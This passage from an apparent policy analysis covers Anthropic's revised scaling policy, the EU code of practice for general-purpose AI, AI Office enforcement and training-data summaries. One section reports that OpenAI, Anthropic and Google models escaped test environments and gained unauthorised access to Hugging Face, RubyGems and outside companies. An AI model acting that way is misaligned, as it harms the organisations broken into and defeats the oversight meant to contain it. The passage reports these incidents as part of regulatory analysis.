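A promise to pause could hurt a company more than any other commitment in a safety framework, because competitors can overtake it if it stops. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back releases whenever its ability to build new models got ahead of its safety procedures, except in extreme emergencies. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

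Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

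Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said in its announcement that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers.

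In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, described the rewrite mainly as the repair of a flawed design and said that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

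Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the decision itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that people had relied on the commitment and that abandoning it would make future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with dropping it. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company wouldn't have kept, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

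The case is good evidence that a voluntary commitment is fragile when a company could lose its competitive position by keeping it. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had led to a pause. The case is weaker evidence that competition alone was responsible, since no single company could have achieved some of the safeguards, whatever it spent. Anthropic kept or expanded the less demanding parts of the policy. It kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and it added public risk reports every three to six months and a published list of safety goals. After the GDPR, websites similarly kept their new privacy policies but went back to using more outside vendors.

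Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) about chemical and biological weapons. Several departments had to cooperate on this, and the published target gave them a reason to. This is an insider's account, but it suggests the baseline includes some real safety work as well as documents.

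### Did lawmakers copy the companies, or did companies anticipate the laws?

The dates support the view that lawmakers copied existing practice. Anthropic published its first framework two years before SB 53 became law, and the company says that the principles behind such frameworks informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. Karnofsky observed in policy discussions that officials cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and concluded that it is much easier to require what developers already do. If so, legislators chose these duties partly because they were easy to meet. A company that already had a framework could comply early with little extra effort, so its early compliance would reveal little about how it would treat a more demanding duty.

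Evidence also suggests that people expected laws from the start. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. At Seoul, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the new commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, supported voluntary policies in 2023 partly because he thought they would make effective regulation more likely. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the case for such policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation.

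These people hoped to influence future laws, which is different from complying with one early. In September 2023 SB 53 did not exist and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so the first framework can't have been anticipatory compliance in any strict sense. This is less clear for the nine companies that published after Seoul. All twelve frameworks existed by March 2025, so those nine companies published theirs within about ten months. In that period the EU published the AI Act and started drafting the code, and the deadline companies had accepted at Seoul arrived, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the law from those of the pledge.

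Judging by which companies published frameworks, the pledge seems the more likely motive. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments, ten at the summit and two (Magic and NVIDIA) later, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and published no framework. Mistral, a French company with good reason to prepare for EU law, signed but has no public framework. However, the EU code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could have written one without publishing it.

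Internal records such as board papers and budgets from 2023 and 2024 could reveal whether companies wrote frameworks to meet specific legal drafts, to satisfy governments at a summit, or for reasons of their own. Another test is whether companies cut back when a law becomes less likely, as would be expected if they wrote their frameworks in anticipation of laws. Anthropic mentioned the political climate when it dropped the pause, but Karnofsky says that no regulation had come close to requiring one, so the company was not abandoning preparations for a known duty.

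Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53, and it handles legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents. This also allows a comparison of voluntary and legally required commitments within one company. Material that appears only in the legal document is probably there because of the law. SaferAI had both documents and scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, which suggests that the law required little that was new from Anthropic. The result might be different at a company with a less comprehensive voluntary policy.

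A law that copies existing practice can still have an effect if that practice would otherwise have weakened. Similarly, the GDPR seems to have slowed the growth of online tracking without reversing it. If companies covered by SB 53 leave their safety frameworks unchanged while companies without a legal duty weaken or withdraw theirs, the law will have made a difference, even though comparing the covered companies before and after the law would show no change.

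## Signing the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the summer of 2025, most of the leading Western AI developers signed the EU's code of practice, a year before the Commission could fine them for breaking the underlying rules. A senior executive only had to complete one form to sign. Following the code takes far more work, most of which outsiders can't see, so a signature is weak evidence that a company changed anything.

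### What signatories agreed to do

Companies were expecting the code when the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it covers began to apply. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation and more than 1,400 participants. The code has three chapters, and a company can sign one without the others. The AI Act binds every provider, whether or not it signs the code.

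Two of the chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter is mainly a standard form for documenting a model, which the provider keeps up to date for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. Providers that sign the copyright chapter agree to adopt a copyright policy, respect machine-readable signals from website owners who don't want their content used, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

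The safety and security chapter applies to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. These providers must first write a safety framework, finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and then give the AI Office a copy.

Before releasing the model, the provider must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. The provider tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider can't find anyone qualified.

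If a risk exceeds the limit, the provider adds safeguards, or it delays or restricts the model. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from theft, including by the company's own staff. The provider then explains in a model report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally have this report by the time the model goes on the market, but the provider doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

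After release, the provider monitors how people use the model, keeps the report up to date and tells the AI Office about serious incidents. The first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by the model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Most of this had precedents in the industry, as SaferAI found when it compared company documents with a draft of the code. Reporting to a regulator by a deadline was newer.

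### What the Commission offered in return

Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission says that it will mainly check whether signatories are following the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. One way is a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's, so even companies that refused to sign had reason to measure themselves against it.

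The Commission also says that if signatories do not implement everything at once, the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith and, until 2 August 2026, "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On another explanatory page, the Commission says only that the office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments", and gives cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might take time.

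*What a grace period for AI companies means* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission at first denied that there was a grace period, although internal documents and private meetings confirmed that there was one, as an incentive to sign the code. Bertuzzi thinks it might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

The promise gave signatories less of an advantage than it seems to, because the Commission couldn't fine non-signatories that year either. Its main value was probably some assurance that the AI Office would not punish a signatory in late 2026 for having released a model in 2025 before it was fully prepared. The promise also encouraged companies to sign early and put off the expensive parts of the code, because they could look cooperative while implementing it slowly, and the Commission lets signatories withdraw at any time.

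The companies' explanations don't suggest that they expected to change much. OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text. The company said the code reinforced safety measures that OpenAI had already pioneered. Most of the statement is about its plans for data centres, schools and government partnerships in Europe, one of its largest markets. Google said it would sign but warned that the regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

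### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones. They disagree partly because the Act sets out the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in fairly general terms, while the code specifies outside evaluators and reporting deadlines. A company that planned to satisfy the Act with less would reasonably see those details as extra duties.

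xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright part an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Signing the code did not stop xAI from weakening its public safety framework. Within weeks, it dropped the framework's commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, although the chapter it had signed includes outside evaluation. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document, or may have relied on the grace period to catch up later.

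### Who left the list

In April 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. By September, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names plus xAI. AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight names were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

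The Commission gives no reason for the departures. None of the eight is a well-known developer of general-purpose models. Some may have signed when doing so had no consequences for them, then withdrawn as enforcement approached. The AI Office may also have removed firms that turned out not to provide such models, although it had invited "potential future" providers to sign too.

The larger companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) were all still on the list after the Commission's promised year of leniency ended, so they had not signed only for that leniency. No major Chinese developer appears on either list.

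### What the companies did in the unenforced year

The clearest public response to the code is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, more than ten months after OpenAI announced that it would sign and nine weeks before enforcement started. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that the document builds on its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary safety policy it has had since 2023, and shows how the company's practices align with the code and other emerging legal requirements. Together, the two frameworks cover the main tasks in the code's safety chapter: risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting, security, incident response, outside expertise and regular updates.

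By the content test, the law caused this document, though California's SB 53 may have contributed. The timing resembles the late rewriting of privacy policies before the GDPR. But OpenAI may have given the AI Office an earlier version in confidence, in which case it could have complied months before it chose to publish.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safety work changed. The company issued statements in July 2025 and on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement. Both mention the Preparedness Framework, the "system cards" that describe a model's risks and test results, a network of outside testers, and the Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave. All of these existed before the code. The main addition to this list of general safety practices in 2026 is the Frontier Governance Framework. By OpenAI's own account, the code mostly led it to describe existing work in a new document,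 though the company has an interest in presenting its good practices as older than the law.

Some smaller changes are easier to attribute to the code. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, links to a form they can use to request model documentation. Rightsholders and others can use the same form to complain about OpenAI's compliance with the code's copyright chapter. OpenAI would have had no reason to invite such complaints without the code.

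The other large signatories provide less evidence. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had published safety frameworks by March 2025, before the code was final, and Microsoft's already had the title that OpenAI later chose for its own. Anthropic wrote its December 2025 compliance framework for California's SB 53. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code required signatories to cover that risk. The addition fits the content test well, since few companies had tracked manipulation, but Google DeepMind presented it as a product of its own research. Mistral signed the whole code but had no public framework.

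Outsiders can't settle these questions because the most informative documents are confidential. The AI Office receives the full frameworks and model reports, but signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out security details and trade secrets. Incident reports also go to the office, not the public. xAI could therefore have an excellent programme of outside testing that the AI Office knows about but the public doesn't. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the office, to discuss how to apply the code.

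### Incidents that tested the reporting duty

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google disclosed a similar accident, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

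The code requires providers to manage risks and report serious failures, but not to prevent every one, so these accidents don't prove that the companies broke it. They do test the reporting duty, which already applied in July although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

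If so, OpenAI complied with an important duty before anyone could penalise it for failing to. The case is less impressive because OpenAI also announced the break-in publicly and enforcement was only days away. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

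In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. By contrast with the previous case, OpenAI had filed no formal report by September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves unclear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv describes this one as recently discovered, so OpenAI may not have known about it during the spring. With those reservations, the two cases suggest that signatories reported incidents unevenly at the end of the year without enforcement.

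### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was "very cooperative" during the first year. Mätzler says the tone changed in August, when the office expected providers to have used that time to check whether the rules covered their models, prepare their documentation, and either sign the code or meet its standards another way.

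The EU sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

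Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The office asked how they would stop people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

A provider that had fully implemented the safety chapter would already have answered most of this in its framework and model reports. The questions therefore suggest that the AI Office still lacked basic information from some developers after a year. Signatories were not necessarily at fault, because the office may have sent the questions to companies outside the code, or may have wanted formal answers that it could use as evidence. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the office was already in close dialogue with them. Early cooperation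 seems to have slightly reduced the scrutiny those companies faced, as the theory of responsive regulation predicts.

The requests were a mild first step. A company that ignores one can expect a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores both. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before possible formal investigations.

### How much the AI Office can do

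Critics wanted the office to move faster. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Benifei said the office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August, and some of those companies release several models a year. Procedure also slowed the start, because the detailed rules on evaluating models and running cases that can end in a fine came into force only on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).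 In September, Euronews reported that the EU had waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

The Commission spoke more firmly than it acted. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall models.

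In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Office had asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security as a result.

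On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months had passed without a formal case or a fine, which is slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

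The investigations would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models were in testing when they escaped. The Commission argues that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is hard to interpret how the Act applies to unreleased models because it is product legislation, built around placing products on the market.

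The code could help the AI Office here. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under it. These are more specific than the Act and include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Signing the code placed little burden on companies in 2025 but could therefore place a heavy one on them later, though a company can still withdraw its signature.

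In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties on AI providers rely on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

### The code on AI-generated content

The EU has a second voluntary code for AI, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which attracted far more signatures. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, just before the duties it covers began to apply on 2 August, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The code has one section for companies that provide generative AI systems and another for organisations that use them. Lufthansa and Getty Images signed the second section. About half of all signatories are small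 or recently founded companies.

The numbers differ mostly because few companies develop general-purpose models, while thousands publish AI-generated text or images. The legal timetable was also stricter, since the duties for AI-generated content were enforceable as soon as they applied. Companies that put a new system on the market after 2 August had to mark its output from the first day, although providers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The rush of signatures just before the deadline fits the pattern of companies waiting until the date is close and certain.

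Meta signed this code, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its refusal to sign the first code a year earlier therefore wasn't a rejection of voluntary EU codes in general, which makes its objections to that code's content more credible. Marking content is also a narrower commitment than reporting a model's dangers to a regulator.

Outsiders can check compliance with the second code much more easily, because the marks are in the product. OpenAI says it attaches a record of origin and an invisible watermark to images, has begun extending this to audio and is still working on text. Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's verification page to check for the mark.

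## Training-data summaries, an EU duty that went a year without enforcement

Most of the documents that companies write under the code of practice go to the AI Office in confidence, but the AI Act requires every provider to publish a training-data summary online by the day a new model goes on the EU market. Anyone can check whether the summary exists, when it appeared and what is in it, which makes it the best-measured case of what AI developers did in the year without enforcement that began on 2 August 2025.

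### What a provider has to publish

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each general-purpose model, following a template from the AI Office. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights under EU law, according to a recital.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty applied. The template has three parts. In the first, the provider names the model, gives the date it went on the EU market and picks one of three broad size ranges for each type of data. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The second covers data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material the provider scraped from the web, data from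 its users, and synthetic data that other AI models generated. In the third, the provider describes how it respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The field on web scraping would reveal the most. Providers must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could check the list for its own site. If the site isn't there, the Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that the provider answer the newspaper's enquiry.

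Open Future, a European think tank, criticised the template as watered down in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets instead of broad ranges. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so it asked for more detail about public sources than about private ones.

### From five summaries to eighty

Four months after the duty began to apply, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at three new model families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series. None of the companies had used the template. Each had written a short passage about training data in its technical documentation, and OpenAI's was a single sentence.

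The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, then searched more widely, using search engines and chatbots before going through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). By 12 January 2026 it had found five summaries. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. The fifth was a document for Microsoft's small Phi-4 model that resembled the template but didn't carry its title. The lab found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

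Little had changed by 24 March, when ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four providers, all with small or open-source models, had published a summary.

The large developers began to publish in early summer. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, an independent count from July, lists eleven models from seven providers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had each published one summary by then, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published none. The next count, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), came five days after enforcement began. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by early December.

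| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Summaries found | Models without one | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 | not counted | – |
| July | Maynard | 11 | not counted | – |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries rose steeply around the start of enforcement. It then doubled in four months, but the share of models with a summary fell slightly, so a backlog remained despite the AI Office's new powers. In August the lab pointed out that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol still had none in December.

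Both percentages are rough, and the December one is probably too high. The lab's list of missing summaries contains no Chinese models, although the lab had complained in August that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi had published no summaries for their recent models. The 80 include at least eleven Microsoft models from before August 2025, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Older models don't need a summary until August 2027, and the lab left them out of its August count. Without those eleven, the December share is 69 of 115, or 60 percent.

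The count of 46 missing summaries may also be too high, because providers are allowed to use one summary for several models if its content would be identical. Google, for example, has two summaries on the list and 14 models without one, but it writes its summaries for whole families of models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each, and important checks carry more weight. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a score for transparency. Those on accessibility and comprehension produce a score for usefulness, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information. The lab converts both scores into grades from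 A+ to F.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
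| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

A low grade doesn't prove that a provider broke the law. The lab scores optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that go beyond the legal minimum, so a summary that only meets that minimum could get a mediocre grade. When Blankvoort and colleagues published the method, they had not yet tested it with rightsholders, large providers or the AI Office.

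The template was also easier for small open developers to fill in. Maynard notes that Apertus and SmolLM3, Hugging Face's model, were built without customer data, commercially licensed data or the developers' own crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically). The lab skips questions that don't apply, so these developers had fewer chances to lose marks. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about that. A company that scrapes the web, licenses archives and trains on its customers' conversations has much more to explain.

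That accounts for part of the gap, but the large developers also gave vague answers to questions that did apply to them. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary 93 percent for transparency about synthetic data, where OpenAI names several of the models it used, but 24 percent for usefulness on scraped data. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic the same score for usefulness on scraped data.

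### What the large developers left out

In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had said which websites it crawled. OpenAI listed categories in the domain field for GPT-5.2, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites, so publishers could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had taken their articles.

OpenAI might defend this by pointing to the Commission's notice, which twice describes the domain list as a summary in "summarised narrative form". MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope after the template came out. But the instructions in the field call for a list of domain names, give "example.com" as the format and suggest attaching the list as a file.

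Other gaps make the summaries hard to check. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages that version contained. Mistral didn't name its crawler, and website owners need the name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter out illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok had nothing about removing child sexual abuse material.

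The lab also had trouble finding the documents. The Commission wants them clearly visible on the provider's website and alongside the model wherever the provider distributes it. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's on separate pages almost by accident.

Maynard considers the summaries' answers about user data a real disclosure, since OpenAI and Meta confirm that they train on data from their products. The size ranges are much less informative, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 are in the same top range for text as SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Nobody outside the companies verifies any of the answers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that even a full account of a dataset's contents would make companies accountable, because the practices and reasoning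 behind the dataset would stay hidden.

Companies may have left out the domains in particular because several developers face lawsuits over training data, and a list of scraped sites would help the plaintiffs. The lab found that none of the data sources at issue in those lawsuits appeared in the summaries. Open Future suggests instead that the companies don't want to admit that they all train on much the same data, which is whatever public data they can reach. If so, the lists would be nearly identical, so they would reveal no trade secrets.

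### Who published and who didn't

Signing the code of practice made little visible difference to whether developers published summaries. Meta refused to sign but had published a summary for Muse Spark by July, when the signatories Anthropic and Mistral had none. In December the lab listed three Meta models with summaries and none without. Google and OpenAI had signed, but their models from late 2025 went without summaries for months. The Commission treats the template as separate from the code, so signatories had made no extra promise about it. Open Future argues that by signing they had at least acknowledged the duty.

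Chinese developers mostly waited until after August. On 7 August the lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Those three were probably complying in the ordinary way rather than ahead of enforcement, perhaps after the AI Office had sent them questions.

On the lab's December list, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have summaries only for models released after 2 August 2025. None of them had started on summaries for their older models, which are due in 2027. This is what one would expect if the companies were working to the legal dates, though they may simply care more about documenting products they are still promoting.

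Microsoft is the exception because it published summaries of the training data for its Phi models well before August 2027, when the duty begins to apply to those models. The lab has graded only one of these summaries, for Phi-4, and its grades are the lowest on the list. Microsoft answered the template's yes-or-no question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

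Every Claude model on the lab's lists from Opus 4.7 onwards has a summary. The six without one are all earlier versions, starting with Opus 4.1, and the lab considers their summaries overdue. Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries for new releases without going back to add them for older models.

### Whether enforcement caused the rise

The dates on the documents are better evidence than the counts because they don't depend on how hard anyone searched. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI had put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, so the summary was 231 days late. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 23 July, the day the model came out. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 was also out by late July, according to Maynard.

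OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 29 July, but the lab had already graded a GPT-5.5 summary dated 26 June. OpenAI evidently revises its summaries without changing the version number. An earlier summary for GPT-5.2 could therefore have existed too, though this is unlikely because Maynard's July count included only GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

By the time OpenAI released its next major model, the AI Office could impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model went on the EU market, so it was on time. OpenAI had been more than seven months late during the period without enforcement.

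Google and OpenAI suggested that they needed time to prepare, telling Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, as Blankvoort and colleagues report; Mistral didn't reply. Nine days was certainly too short to complete an unfamiliar form. The domain list might take months to compile, but OpenAI didn't compile one. Its GPT-5.2 summary is seven pages of mostly general description, which it could have written in December. Preparation time also can't explain why companies with different data and legal teams finished in the same two weeks of July.

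*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams could produce a summary, well-funded companies could too. The small teams had much less to disclose, which weakens the argument, but their summaries do show that the template was usable by January.

The number of summaries would rise as more models came out, even if companies didn't change their behavior. This can't explain the summer rise, since GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series were all on the market by December 2025 without summaries, and some of the July documents were for models that had been out for months. It does explain much of the increase after August. Between August and December, the lab's list gained 41 summaries while its count of models without one grew by 26, roughly the same ratio as before.

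Better searching may also have contributed. The lab asks the public for tips and could have later found documents it missed in January. Some of Microsoft's summaries for older Phi models may be examples, since the one for Phi-4 was already online in January. But the lab's January search gave first priority to the large developers, and Maynard, searching separately six months later, also found nothing from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

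Public criticism is harder to rule out. Open Future, the lab and Euractiv drew attention to the missing summaries between December and March. The lab also presented its paper at a conference in June, the same month as OpenAI's first known summary. But if criticism alone had been enough, the companies would probably have responded in the spring.

Approaching enforcement remains the best explanation for the summer rise. Open Future suggested this in December 2025, when it described providers as buying time until August and waiting for a competitor to publish first. The decision rule for early compliance also predicts the rise. Writing a summary costs little, but publishing one immediately gives rightsholders and competitors something to use, so a company saves money by waiting until the last safe moment. All of these summaries were legally late, though those from June and July came slightly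 ahead of enforcement.

Enforcement has not yet changed the content of the summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra repeats the one for GPT-5.2 almost word for word, and still lists categories instead of domain names. One of the few differences is that the crawling period now starts in March 2013, before OpenAI existed, instead of about 2018. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it may have included data that others collected.

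The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but it won't investigate whether a company used a particular book or article, according to the Commission's notice. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was already questioning in January whether leading developers complied. The office was still investigating the summaries in early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab. Until it decides whether companies can give categories instead of names, they have little reason to publish the names.

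## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

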